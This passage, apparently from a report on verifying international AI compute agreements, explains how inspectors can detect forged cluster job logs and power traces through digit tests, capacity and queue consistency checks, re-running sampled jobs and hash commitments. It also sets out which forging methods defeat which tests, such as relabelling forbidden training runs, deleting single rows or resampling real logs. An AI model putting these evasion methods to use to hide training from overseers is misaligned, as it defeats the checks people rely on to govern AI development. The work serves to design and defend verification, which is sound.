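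This calculation assumes that each reading is independent of the one before. In a real trace, if two stretches agree at one moment, they are more likely to agree at the next, because the chips are probably in the same state. Let q be the probability that the next readings agree when the current ones do. The probability of a 60-reading match is then

(1/10) × q<sup>59</sup>

| q | Probability of a 60-reading match | Expected chance matches in a month |
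|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 10<sup>−60</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>−49</sup> |
| 0.5 | 1.7 × 10<sup>−19</sup> | 0.0000001 |
| 0.7 | 7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | About 60 |
| 0.9 | 0.0002 | About 170 million |

An idle chip that reports 35 watts all night would produce constant matches between its own readings. Inspectors should therefore leave out idle time, estimate q from reference data and record the longest match in genuine traces. They should also ask for unrounded readings. NVIDIA's software reports power in milliwatts, and two such readings will probably agree by chance much less often than two in whole watts.

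A forger may alter the copies slightly, as in the mileage data, so that no readings match exactly. Inspectors can then look for stretches that rise and fall together, but genuine traces also do this because chips that share a training job slow down and pause for checkpoints at the same moments. Inspectors can subtract the job's average pattern and compare what remains, which should be mostly noise particular to each chip. With 600 independent readings per stretch, the highest chance correlation among 840 billion comparisons would be about 0.3. If a forger had copied a stretch and added new noise as strong as the original, the correlation would be about 0.7.

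None of these comparisons can detect a copied trace if the developer withholds the original, because the copy has real noise and the right lag, and nothing in the inspectors' files matches it. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same weakness, because a replay also reproduces the sensor's noise.

Industrial systems guard against replayed readings by making new readings unpredictable. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* describes systems that encode each measurement with changing random values, so that an old measurement no longer decodes correctly. Other systems add a small random signal, called a watermark, to the plant's controls and check that the sensors respond to it. On a cluster, inspectors could run a short test program at a random time and look for its effect in the trace. Rahman and Tajdari propose that chips sign their readings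 with a key built into the hardware and include a fresh random number to prevent replay. Inspectors would have to set up these measures before the work takes place, so they can't use them to authenticate traces that the developer has already recorded.

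## Which signatures are hard to imitate?

Inspectors have to rely on statistical tests for records that already exist, and the developer may know those tests and try them on a false log first. Tests of a single column are the easiest to defeat this way, because the forger only has to get one set of numbers right.

### Forgers who know Benford's law

Barabesi and colleagues asked how investigators could catch traders who know that customs services compare first digits with Benford's law. In their model, such a trader takes the first digit of a false value from a number A that follows the law, and the remaining digits from an unrelated number B:

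significand of the false value = first digit of A + fractional part of B's significand

If A is 2,922 and B is 4,715, the false significand is 2.715. A first-digit test can't detect this, because the first digits follow the law. In simulations with a false positive rate of 1%, the chi-square test flagged about 1% of the forged samples.

The researchers therefore designed tests that concentrate on the remaining digits. Under Benford's law, the fractional part of the significand is below u with probability

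F(u) = Σ log<sub>10</sub>(1 + u/d), summed over d from 1 to 9

F(0.5) is 54.7%, whereas a forger whose later digits are all equally common would get 50%. One new test uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the observed fractional parts with F.

Another test uses a less familiar property of the law, that the significands beginning with each digit from 1 to 9 should have equal totals on average. Significands that begin with 9 are rarer but larger, and the two effects cancel. If the later digits are evenly spread, significands beginning with 1 average 1.50 instead of 1.44, and their total is about 4% too high. The researchers calculate a statistic from the nine totals and subtract the first-digit chi-square, which leaves mostly the evidence from the later digits. A combined test takes the smaller of the two tests' p-values and corrects for that choice.

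The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%. The standard deviations are those of the natural logarithm.

| Source of the later digits | Ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, 500 values | Combined test, 200 values | Combined test, 500 values | Combined test, 1,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 20 | 2% | 19% | 56% | 90% |
| Lognormal, standard deviation 0.3 | 3% | 75% | 99.6% | 100% |
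| Lognormal, standard deviation 0.5 | 1% | 8% | 24% | 56% |
| Lognormal, standard deviation 0.6 | 1% | 3% | 8% | 18% |

The new tests are a large improvement, but their detection rate falls quickly as the lognormal distribution widens, because the later digits of a wide distribution are close to Benford's law. The durations on the Helios clusters had an estimated standard deviation of 2.6. If a forger's invented durations were spread that widely, their later digits would follow Benford's law almost perfectly.

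Even then, the forgery would leave a small trace. In numbers that follow Benford's law, the first digit and the fractional part of the significand have a correlation of 0.056, which falls to zero if the forger takes the two from unrelated numbers. Inspectors who tested only this correlation would need about 3,700 durations to detect its absence 80% of the time, at a false positive rate of 1%.

Barabesi and colleagues applied the tests to two traders whom investigators in an EU country considered suspicious. The first digits of trader A's 290 distinct declared values fitted the law well (p ≈ 0.6), and three other standard tests also found nothing, but all the new tests gave p-values below 0.01. The first digits of trader B's 2,298 distinct values fitted equally well (p = 0.58). This was odd, because the number of kinds of goods trader B dealt in was only about 5% of the number of transactions,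 well below the 20% at which the researchers expect the law to hold. The combined tests gave p-values of 0.003 and 0.004. The researchers don't say that either trader committed fraud, since a lawful feature of the business could also affect the digits.

Tests on job durations would need to account for the number of digits recorded, which matters less for customs values. When the researchers cut genuine Benford values to two significant digits, the combined tests flagged every sample of 500. With three digits, they flagged about 2%. A log that records whole seconds has at most two digits for any job shorter than 100 seconds, and the median job at Acme lasted two minutes. Inspectors would have to calculate the p-values from simulated durations with the same numbers of digits, as the researchers did for the two traders.

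None of these tests can detect a forger who draws whole numbers from a Benford distribution. The detection rate then equals the false positive rate, however many records the inspectors have. Comparing the column with a site's earlier logs is a better test, because genuine durations also contain features such as a pile-up at the time limit. But the developer has those logs too, and can run the same comparison on its false column.

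### Constraints that link the rows

Suppose someone shuffles the durations in a genuine log among its jobs. Every test of the duration column alone gives the same result as before, but some jobs now run for days past their time limits, and others hold chips that a different job was using. The shuffling has destroyed the log's joint structure, which is the relations between its fields and rows.

**Capacity.** The jobs running at any moment can't hold more chips than the cluster has. Suppose jobs 48211 and 48213 from the example log ran on a cluster of 25 eight-chip machines (200 chips), and a forger added a 16-chip job from 14:00 to 18:00.

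| Time | Event | Chips in use |
|---|---|---|
| 11:40:18 | Job 48211 starts | 64 |
| 12:31:55 | Job 48213 starts | 192 |
| 14:00:00 | Invented job starts | 208 |
| 18:00:00 | Invented job ends | 192 |
| 21:07:12 | Job 48213 ends | 64 |

For four hours, the log shows eight more chips in use than exist. Genuine logs also exceed capacity at times, but an overlap caused by a late end time should last only seconds. The check is stricter if the log names the machines each job used, as the *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* does. An invented job must then fit on particular machines as well as within the cluster's total capacity.

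**Waiting.** Job 48213 was submitted at 10:20:03 with a request for 128 chips and started at 12:31:55. The log should show why it waited. Usually, fewer than 128 chips were free during that time, and another job ended just before 12:31:55. Exceptions can occur when, for example, the scheduler holds a job back because its user has reached a quota, or lets a small job start before a large one because the small job fits into a gap (*backfilling*).

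Inspectors could check each start time separately by asking whether the scheduler's rules allowed it, given the jobs recorded as running and waiting at that moment. This would be more reliable than reproducing all the start times by running the submissions through a copy of the scheduler, because small errors would spread, as they did in Tsafrir and Feitelson's simulation. Checking each start could also expose altered values. If someone shortens a job's recorded duration, its machines seem to stand idle while other jobs wait for them.

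**Failures.** When a machine crashes, every job on it ends. If eight one-chip jobs shared the machine, eight rows should end at about the same time, and no new job should start there until the machine is working again. Crashes should also affect large jobs more often. If each machine fails at random once every L days on average, a job on m machines that would take t days finishes without a machine failure with probability

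e<sup>−mt/L</sup>

With L = 1,000, a job on 16 machines has about an 89% chance of running for a week without a hardware failure, while a job on 250 machines has only an 8% chance of running for ten days without one. A log in which hardware failures stop small and large jobs equally often would need an explanation, such as training software that can replace a broken machine without ending the job.

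**Repetition.** *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (2026) analyses more than 35 million jobs from two supercomputers, Fugaku in Japan and Eagle in the United States. The average user submitted about 7,000 jobs on Fugaku and 11,000 on Eagle, many of them alike. Similar jobs also tend to arrive close together. In *Resampling with Feedback*, Feitelson explains that only a few users are active in any given week, each running a few programs, and that the group of active users changes over the months.

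Inspectors can count how often a job has the same size as the same user's previous job. Suppose a user runs 50 jobs on 8 chips and then 50 on 64 chips. Of the 99 pairs of successive jobs, 98 match. If the order were random, about 49 would. A forger who drew each row independently would also get about 49 matches, even with the right number of jobs of each size.

**Reactions.** Users also respond to the cluster and to one another. In logs from eight supercomputers and clusters, Feitelson reports that the longer a job took from submission to completion, the longer its user usually waited before submitting another. On three of the systems, weeks with very demanding jobs had relatively few jobs, and weeks with many jobs had only small ones. AI agents may react differently from people, so inspectors would need recent reference data for both patterns.

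**Time limits.** Another possible test is to compare each job's duration with its time limit. In logs from two supercomputers, many jobs used 100% of the time requested because the scheduler stopped them there. Among the other jobs, apart from the very short ones, every percentage was about equally common. In the example log, job 48210 used 20% of its limit and job 48213 used 36%. A forger might choose time limits that predict durations more accurately than real users' limits do.

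**Competition for chips.** When a cluster is nearly full, one kind of work can grow only if another shrinks. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, studied this in a 185-day record of 155,410 chips at Alibaba. The record contained no power readings, so Li estimated power from chip use, removed slow trends and calculated

R = standard deviation of the total / √(sum of the separate variances)

R is 1 if the parts vary independently. For different types of work on the same cluster, the median R was 0.65, so the total varied much less than it would if they were independent. Across clusters, R was 1.76, so the clusters tended to rise and fall together. A forger who generated each type of work and each cluster separately would get an R of about 1 in both cases.

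Li could attribute only about a third of the excess variation across clusters to daily and weekly patterns and changes in capacity. A forger would therefore find it hard to simulate the cause, but inspectors would also find it hard to say what R should be at another company.

### What simple simulators leave out

Engineers already write programs that simulate the jobs on an AI cluster, usually to predict its electricity demand. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues, 2026) describes one that satisfies several of the constraints above. Jobs arrive in batches that follow daily, weekly and yearly cycles. The program draws each job's machine count from a heavy-tailed distribution over powers of two, and its duration from a mixture of two lognormal distributions with typical values of about one hour and twelve hours. Jobs wait in a queue until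 enough machines are free, so the simulated cluster never exceeds its capacity.

The researchers compared the results with a reference simulation of a 2,840-machine facility, which was based on measurements. When 80% of the machines were busy on average, 76.0% of jobs queued, compared with 75.6% in the reference. Average power was within 1% of the reference at all four levels of use tested. Its standard deviation was 6–8% lower than in the reference at the three higher levels, which the researchers attribute to slightly less bursty arrivals.

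A log from this program would still fail tests of how job properties relate to each other, because the program draws each job's size independently of its duration, its arrival time and the other jobs running. At Philly, larger jobs tended to run longer. If the logarithms of size and duration had a correlation of 0.2 in a site's genuine logs, about 440 simulated jobs would be enough for a test with a 1% false positive rate to detect the missing correlation 95% of the time. The program also gives unrelated sizes to jobs that arrive in the same batch, whereas a real user who submits 50 jobs at once usually wants similar ones. It leaves out individual users and failed jobs because electricity planners don't need them.

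These omissions are easy to repair once someone notices them. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) presents a simulator that makes a job's run time depend on its number of chips, and the resulting combinations of run time and chip count match a real log reasonably well. Fixed rules are even easier to reproduce, since a program can block jobs from starting when no chips are free.

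Features that nobody has thought to include are a bigger problem for a forger. Feitelson gives three examples that scheduling researchers overlooked at first: the inaccuracy of users' time limits, the daily cycle, and the tendency of similar jobs to arrive close together. Each turned out to change simulation results.

Inspectors have the same difficulty, because they can't write a test for a feature they don't know about. They could instead train a classifier to distinguish the suspect log from the site's earlier ones, without specifying the difference in advance. But a classifier would also detect genuine changes, such as SAKURAONE's move from broad training to fine-tuning, so inspectors would have to find out what it had detected.

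### Logs made from real logs

Joint structure is easier to imitate for a forger who starts with genuine records. Feitelson reused real jobs instead of modelling them, to preserve features that models overlook. His method, *resampling*, splits a log into its users' histories and combines a random selection of them into a new log. Each history keeps its repetitions, rounded time limits and link between job size and duration, along with features that no researcher has noticed.

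Mixing the histories alone would create contradictions, because each user was reacting to a queue that no longer exists. Feitelson therefore adds feedback by making simulated users wait for their jobs to finish before submitting more. The method is meant for testing new schedulers, but it also produces the most realistic false logs of any published method.

Feitelson tested how realistic resampled logs are by running each original log and a thousand resampled versions of it through the same simulated scheduler, then comparing their average waiting times. The original's average was typical of the resampled versions for two supercomputers, but noticeably different for a third, Blue Horizon. Waiting time is only one measurement, and Feitelson doesn't report whether a classifier could tell the resampled logs from real ones.

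Resampled logs take their rows from real jobs, so sizes, durations and time limits recur in the same order as in the original log. As with copied traces, inspectors need the original for comparison. With it, a search for copied rows should find long matching sequences.

Machine-learning programs can also generate new rows from real ones. Park, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *AI Surrogate Model for Distributed Computing Workloads*, trained or applied four such programs on 1.3 million job records from ATLAS, a physics experiment at CERN. The table gives three of the paper's measurements.

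| Generator | Error in correlations between pairs of fields | Added error when predicting a job's computing work | Average distance to the closest real record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTABGAN+ | 0.658 | 10.464 | 0.105 |
| TVAE | 0.653 | 5.875 | 0.143 |
| TabDDPM | 0.036 | 0.826 | 0.025 |
| SMOTE | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

For the middle column, the researchers trained a program on each set of synthetic records and tested how well it predicted the amount of computing in real jobs. TabDDPM reproduced the correlations between pairs of fields almost perfectly, but its records were clearly less useful for prediction than real ones. Tests of relations among three or more fields may therefore expose a generator that passes every test on pairs of fields.

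SMOTE did best on both measures because it blends real records with their nearest neighbours, which keeps its output very close to the originals. The researchers count this closeness as a privacy risk, but it would help inspectors who hold the original log, since they could look for rows that are suspiciously similar to old ones. The output of the two less faithful generators was further from the real records.

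All four generators treat each row as independent. The records had only nine fields, with none for users, machines, or start and end times, so the experiment couldn't test capacity, waiting or repetition. A follow-up, *Towards an Introspective Dynamic Model of Globally Distributed Computing Infrastructures* (2025), judged its synthetic records by comparing one field at a time.

Generators built for sequential records still get timestamps wrong. *Seq2Synth* (Kwon, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generators on data such as bank transactions, shop sales and cluster records. On one set of bank records, the best generator scored 0.992 out of 1 when the researchers ignored the order of events, but only 0.759 for timestamps. Some generators gave one customer several records with the same timestamp or left irregular gaps in a regular series. Across seven data sets, 36% of pairs of generators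 swapped places when the researchers ranked them by timestamps instead of by scores that ignore order.

Generators can learn some of these rules with better training. Kim, Ravula and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Realistic Microservice Trace Generators*, trained a language model to write records of the calls that programs make to one another. A call that triggers another must start before it and finish after it. When the model wrote the whole table at once, fewer than a quarter of the records with more than 15 calls were valid. Dividing the task into layers raised accuracy by about 30%, and making the model check its arithmetic raised it by another 23–36%. The model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, released in 2023, so newer models would probably make fewer errors.

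Rare events may remain hard to imitate for longer, because a generator has few examples to learn from. *GenAI for Systems* (2026), a review of AI methods in computing, names extreme values and unusual failures as concerns in synthetic traces. These log entries also matter most to inspectors, since a few large jobs can use most of a cluster's chip-hours. A statistical test on a few dozen large jobs is unlikely to detect fabrication unless the errors are large, so inspectors would learn more by checking each job against the failures, queues and machines around it.

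### Deleted rows

A developer who deletes rows doesn't need to imitate anything. If they choose the rows at random, the rest are a random sample of a genuine log, so every distribution stays the same apart from chance variation. Deleting 500 rows at random from a log of 50,000 would typically change the share of durations with a leading 1 by about 0.02 percentage points. Relations between the fields of a row, such as size and duration, also remain.

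Bursts hardly change either. If V is the variance-to-mean ratio of the hourly job counts and a share p of the rows remains, the new ratio is on average

1 + p(V − 1)

Deleting 1% of the rows from a log with a ratio of 23.5 would lower it to about 23.3.

A developer hiding forbidden work would deliberately choose which rows to leave out of the log, and there might be only one. Leaving out one row would not visibly change a distribution or the result of a digit test, but it would leave a gap in the chips' recorded use. The table shows the size of this gap on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, which has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days.

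| Deleted job | Chip-hours | Share of the month's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 128 chips for 8.6 hours (job 48213) | 1,099 | 0.015% |
| 128 chips for 7 days | 21,504 | 0.30% |
| 500 chips for 10 days | 120,000 | 1.7% |
| 2,000 chips for 10 days | 480,000 | 6.7% |

Whether inspectors notice the gap depends on how much idle time is normal. Use of Saturn, one of the Helios clusters, stayed between 81% and 85% in the summer of 2020. An unexplained drop of 6.7 percentage points would have been conspicuous there, but a drop of 0.3 points would not have stood out from the ordinary variation. Deleting job 48213 would not noticeably change the monthly total.

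The timing of the gap can reveal more than its size. Deleting the 2,000-chip job makes a fifth of the cluster appear free for ten days, beginning and ending abruptly. If other jobs needing fewer than 2,000 chips were waiting then, the scheduler should have started them, so the log would be inconsistent, possibly within hours of the deleted job's start. This inconsistency would not appear if the cluster had no queue.

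Deleting a row may also leave a gap in the job numbers. The IN2P3 log numbers jobs in order of submission, so a missing number would show where a row used to be. Inspectors would have to learn how often numbers are missing from the site's genuine logs. A developer who rewrites the whole log could renumber the jobs, but the new numbers might not match those in billing records or error messages.

Electricity use is harder to hide. If the 2,000 chips drew 600 watts each during the hidden job and would have drawn 100 watts when idle, the job used 240 megawatt-hours more than the edited log implies. An outside meter would record that difference, although it would be easy to miss among the other loads of a large datacentre.

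All these checks depend on knowing how many chips the cluster has. If a developer with 10,000 chips declares only 8,000 and omits the other 2,000 from the log, the declared chips can have a complete and consistent history.

### Relabelled jobs

Relabelling a job changes none of the numbers in its log. The job used the recorded chips for the recorded time and waited in the real queue, and its trace has real noise. Digit tests, regularity tests, and checks of capacity and waiting time would therefore give the same results on the false log as on the true one. Neither more data nor a better test of the same fields would help detect the relabelling.

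Inspectors can still check whether the label fits the job. On Acme's Kalos cluster, the average pretraining job used about 3,400 times as many chip-hours as the average evaluation, so a pretraining run labelled as an evaluation would stand out. If the developer relabels a training job as inference, its utilization trace may not match the label.

Other jobs in the log may also help show whether a job is labelled correctly. Developers usually run shorter trials before a large training run and evaluate the resulting model afterwards. If the log describes a week-long job on 128 chips as the training of a weather model, inspectors could look for earlier trials and later evaluations of that model by the same users. Nobody appears to have measured how often genuine training jobs have these related jobs or how often relabelled ones lack them, and a developer could relabel the related jobs too.

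If an operator labels a forbidden training job as a permitted one of similar size, and the related jobs fit that label, the records contain no numerical evidence that the label is false. Inspectors would need to examine the code, the data or the trained model, or re-run part of the job.

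## What can an inspector conclude from a suspicious result?

If a test has a false positive rate of 5%, a log that it flags doesn't have a 95% chance of being false, because that also depends on how common falsification is. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 logs are false, and that a test flags 80% of the false logs and 5% of the genuine ones. It will flag 80 false logs and 495 genuine ones, so a flagged log is false with a probability of

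80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

Inspectors can add further evidence more easily if they work with odds. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability if the log is false divided by its probability if the log is genuine. For a flag from this test it is 80%/5%, or 16. The rule for using it is

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The odds of falsification are 1 to 99 before the test and 16 to 99 after a flag, which is the same 14% probability. If a second, independent test with the same rates also flags the log, the odds become 256 to 99, a probability of 72%.

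| Share of all logs that are false | Probability of falsification after one flag | After two independent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% |

The last column applies only if nothing except falsification tends to trigger both tests. A faulty clock could disturb both the seconds of the submission times and the gaps between jobs, and the second flag would then add little evidence beyond the first.

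Nobody knows what share of cluster logs would be false under an agreement. Inspectors should therefore state the likelihood ratio separately from the starting odds and show how the conclusion changes with those odds. A credible report from an employee would raise the starting odds before anyone ran a test.

### Running many tests

If inspectors run 20 independent tests on a genuine log, each with a false positive rate of 5%, the probability of at least one flag is

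1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests and an overall threshold of 0.05, each test has a threshold of 0.0025, and at most 5% of genuine logs will fail at least one. The correction also makes forgeries harder to detect. For the forger who types 0 and 5 half as often as chance would, the last-digit test's detection rate falls from 35% to about 7% with 100 jobs, and from 97% to just over 75% with 400. An inspector may therefore detect more forgeries by using a few well-chosen tests than by using many.

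Inspectors who screen many logs could use the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead, which limits the expected share of flags that are wrong. They sort the p-values of all m logs from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × q / m

and flag the first k logs. If q is 20%, an average of at most a fifth of the flags will be wrong, provided that the p-values are accurate and the logs independent. With 1,000 logs, inspectors could flag ten if the tenth-smallest p-value were no more than 0.002.

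Neither method can correct for tests that inspectors ran but didn't count, or for a test they chose after noticing an oddity, as in the Sanna case. Inspectors should therefore write down the tests, thresholds and reference data before they open the log. They could deposit this plan with a third party, so they can't change it later and the developer can't prepare for it. If they notice something unexpected in the log, they can test for it in another month's records.

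### Chance is not the only innocent explanation

A tiny p-value can rule out chance without showing that anyone did anything wrong. Courts have faced this problem with nurses accused of murdering patients. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) describes the American case of Jane Bolding, who was the primary nurse on duty during 57 cardiac arrests. No other nurse's total exceeded five in a comparable period. A government epidemiologist testified that the probability of so many occurring by chance was about one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted Bolding in 1988, finding that the evidence at most placed her at the scene.

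Even a calculated probability can mislead. Green and colleagues mention a Californian couple who won two lotteries on the same day, at estimated odds of one in 26 trillion. Nobody concluded that the lotteries were rigged, because millions of people play and a few will be extraordinarily lucky. Mistakes about coincidence can have severe consequences. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) discusses the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk, who was arrested in 2001, sentenced to life in prison, and declared innocent only in 2010.

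Inspectors should therefore compare falsification with the most plausible innocent cause as well as with chance. Suppose a month's log contains far more 12-hour jobs than any earlier log. For illustration, assume that operators introduce a new time limit in 5% of months and that this produces such an excess 90% of the time, while 1% of logs are false and 2% of those contain such an excess. The odds in favour of a new limit are then

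(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.02) = 225 to 1

even if the p-value under the old limit is one in a billion.

Each innocent cause should leave other evidence that inspectors can look for:

| Innocent cause | What it could change in the log | Question that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler upgrade | Waiting times, order of starts, missing entries | Did the pattern change on the day of the upgrade, and did other clusters with the same upgrade change too? |
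| New time limit | Most common durations and requests | Does a dated copy of the scheduler's settings contain the new limit, and do jobs stop there? |
| Change of project | Job sizes, durations and active users | Do the jobs of users who stayed on the old project look the same as before? |
| Export that rounds times | Last digits, seconds and repeated durations | Do the original database entries for the same jobs contain the missing seconds? |

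An inspector can infer little about the cause of a suspicious result from the size of the statistic. For example, if software rounds every timestamp to the nearest minute when it exports a log, all the seconds become 00. For 1,000 jobs, the chi-square statistic for the last digit is then 9,000, which is far above the cutoff of 16.9 and higher than any plausible forger would produce by typing times by hand.

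A developer could invent an upgrade as easily as a job, so inspectors should prefer evidence that comes from someone else or predates the dispute, such as a supplier's invoice or settings the developer had already handed over. They also need to guard against their own suspicions. Green and colleagues warn that these can unconsciously affect what investigators look for, how they classify it and what they disclose, and recommend *blinding*, which means temporarily withholding facts that could bias an analyst. For a job log, one inspector could remove the dates from several months of records, and another could test them without knowing which month was under suspicion.

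### Choosing reference data

Earlier months from the same cluster are usually the closest match to a suspect month, but a site may not have enough of them. Suppose inspectors rank a suspect month against 24 earlier ones by how unusual it is. If all 25 are genuine and nothing about the cluster has changed, the suspect month has a 1 in 25 chance of ranking as the most unusual, so this test can't achieve a false positive rate below 4%. A rate of 1% would require 99 earlier months, or more than eight years of records. Inspectors could use weeks instead, but consecutive weeks aren't independent.

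Inspectors can compare the log with one from a sister cluster that the same developer runs with the same software. If waiting times shift on both clusters on the same day, an upgrade is a likely cause. If they shift on only one, inspectors should look for a cause particular to that cluster. The comparison is limited because the clusters may run different work and the developer supplies both logs.

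Inspectors can be more confident in logs from a period they observed themselves. They could submit test jobs of known size and duration, then check how the scheduler recorded them, including any rounding or missing fields. But a few observed weeks may not include a large training run or a rush before a product launch. The developer may also postpone unusual work because it knows inspectors are watching. A test based only on those weeks could later flag records of legitimate work as suspicious.

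If the reference data may be false, comparing new records with them can show only that the records changed. A developer who had invented 5% of the rows every month with the same program would pass, and the first honest month after the program stopped might fail. If only some of the reference months are false, they make the normal range look wider than it is and lower the detection rate. Inspectors who distrust a site's history should therefore rely more on records that the developer doesn't control and on checks that don't need a history, such as whether the recorded jobs fit on the available chips.

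### From a flag to an investigation

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an ambiguous finding in steps. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, which may be enough if the cause was a rounded export or a new time limit. They could then investigate the suspicious facility more closely, for example by sampling more of its jobs. The expense and disruption of this investigation would also give developers a reason to keep accurate records. If doubt remained, the two sides could let more people examine the developer's declarations and eventually its code, though this would sacrifice some commercial secrecy. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that clusters be switched off during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties, to deter a developer from combining several ambiguous violations into a serious one.

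An inspector should usually request the raw files first. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) describes checking 526 trials submitted to that journal and obtaining individual patients' data for 153 of them. The odds that he judged a trial's data false were 47 times higher when he had the individual data. Asking for data more often when he was already suspicious could explain part of this difference, but much false data clearly goes unnoticed in summaries. For a cluster, the raw files would include the scheduler's database and settings, and unrounded sensor readings.

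*Fabrication in a study about honesty* (2024) uses the falsified mileage data to explain how a statistician should handle such files. Ideally, the statistician would compare the data with an independent source, in this case the insurer's own file and the customers' forms. Neither seemed to be available, so the statistician could check only whether the numbers were plausible and consistent with each other. These checks still gave strong evidence of fabrication, and the statistician did not have to work out how someone had fabricated the data. The statistician reports the evidence and leaves other reviewers to decide whether it amounts to misconduct and what the motive was.

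Interviews can provide evidence that isn't in any file. Inspectors could ask two engineers separately why a large job stopped early and what they did with the resulting model, then compare the answers with each other and with the log. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple and well established, but their effectiveness depends on how well accomplices can lie.

### Re-running declared jobs

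Inspectors can test a job's record more directly by repeating some of the work. Training saves checkpoints, so they don't need to repeat the whole job. They can choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random, train from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and check whether the result approximately matches the later one. For inference, they can run a random sample of the recorded prompts through the declared model.

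Baker and colleagues explain that a match isn't enough, because inspectors must also establish that the developer could not have produced the same files without doing the declared work. They describe several unsolved problems:

- **Honest jobs may not repeat exactly.** Results can depend on the type of chip and on small random differences in how it orders its arithmetic.
- **The code or data may be designed to deceive.** For example, a supposed training program could copy finished model weights out of its data instead of calculating them.
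- **A developer may join pieces of different training runs.** Only the few places where they meet would look wrong, so random sampling would probably miss them. Inspectors would need a cheap test that they could apply to every segment.
- **The declaration may exaggerate the computing used.** A developer could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or add calculations to the code that it never actually ran.

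Extra requirements, such as verifiably random initial weights and data order, would rule out many of these tricks. Baker and colleagues say that it isn't clear which set of requirements would be sufficient, and that researchers have done only limited experiments.

There has been progress on the first problem. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* argues that inspectors can repeat a calculation exactly if the developer records the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many inputs each chip processed together. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion parameters, using software that imitates the original chip's rounding but isn't yet optimised for speed.

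How inspectors choose the sample matters as much as how they repeat the work. If a fraction p of the records is false and a check always recognises a false one, n random checks will find at least one with a probability of

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Cankaya calculates that after 300 checks without a failure, an inspector can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the records are false, and that 3,000 such checks lower the limit to 0.1%. These figures don't depend on the size of the cluster. But a developer may need to falsify only one row, and if a month's log has 50,000 rows, a random sample of 300 has a 0.6% chance of including it.

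Inspectors can do much better by sampling chip-hours, which means picking a random chip and a random moment and checking whichever job was running there. The forbidden week-long job on 128 chips would take up 0.30% of the monthly capacity of a 10,000-chip cluster. With 300 picks, the chance that at least one lands on it is about 59%, and with 1,000 it is about 95%. Some picks will land on chips that the log lists as idle. These have no job to re-run, so inspectors would need a power reading or other evidence to confirm that the chips were idle.

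### Committing to records before the sample

If the developer learns which records inspectors want before handing anything over, it only has to falsify those. Cankaya's 2026 design, intended for rival states that don't trust each other's hardware, prevents this with *hashes*. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it is practically impossible to construct a different file with the same hash.

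In this design, devices on the cluster's network copy the traffic entering and leaving each group of machines and calculate hashes of it. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the developer keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random, and the developer must put the matching data into a sealed computing environment in its own facility. There, computers trusted by each side repeat the work and release only the agreed result. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar sequence, and adds that the better a cluster's output is explained by permitted work, the less room remains for smuggling out the results of forbidden work.

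According to Cankaya, the developer fails the check outright if the data are missing or don't match their hash. If the data match but the repeated calculation gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so inspectors must investigate. They must also investigate if the computers in the sealed environment give different results from each other.

A developer could apply part of this idea to an ordinary job log by sending inspectors a hash of it every night. Inspectors would then know if someone altered or deleted a row afterwards. But the hash would not reveal that a row was false when the scheduler wrote it, or protect records from before the arrangement began.

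### How a modest chance of detection can deter

Inspectors don't need to catch every violation to discourage them. In the model that Cankaya uses, a developer who wants to keep cheating secret is deterred if

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

If the loss from being caught would be five times the gain from cheating, any detection probability above 20% makes the expected loss larger than the gain. Repeated inspections also raise the overall probability of detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises 80% of the faults in those. A given fault has a 32% chance of discovery in one audit and 68.6% over three, assuming the audits are independent. A forged log that passes a fixed set of tests once would probably pass them again, but testing a new random sample of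 jobs gives inspectors another chance to detect the forgery.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to two countries that agree to pause AI development. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to the value it gets from the agreement, so cooperation can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than that. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret advance would take less time and require more monitoring to deter. In Gan's example, the agreement can last 18.9 months at the assumed monitoring cost and 31.8 months at half that cost, but it can't start at double the cost. These figures depend on assumed national payoffs, so they don't predict how long a real agreement would last.

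False alarms weaken deterrence because honest developers also risk punishment. If inspectors punished every flagged developer, the extra risk from cheating would be the detection rate minus the false positive rate. 20 uncorrected tests would flag 64% of honest logs, so cheating could add at most 36 percentage points to the risk of punishment. Cankaya warns that developers have less to fear from detection if they can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but also that an agreement that treats every technical fault as a violation will soon collapse. Both sides therefore need to agree in advance on a procedure for deciding whether an anomaly is a malfunction or a violation.

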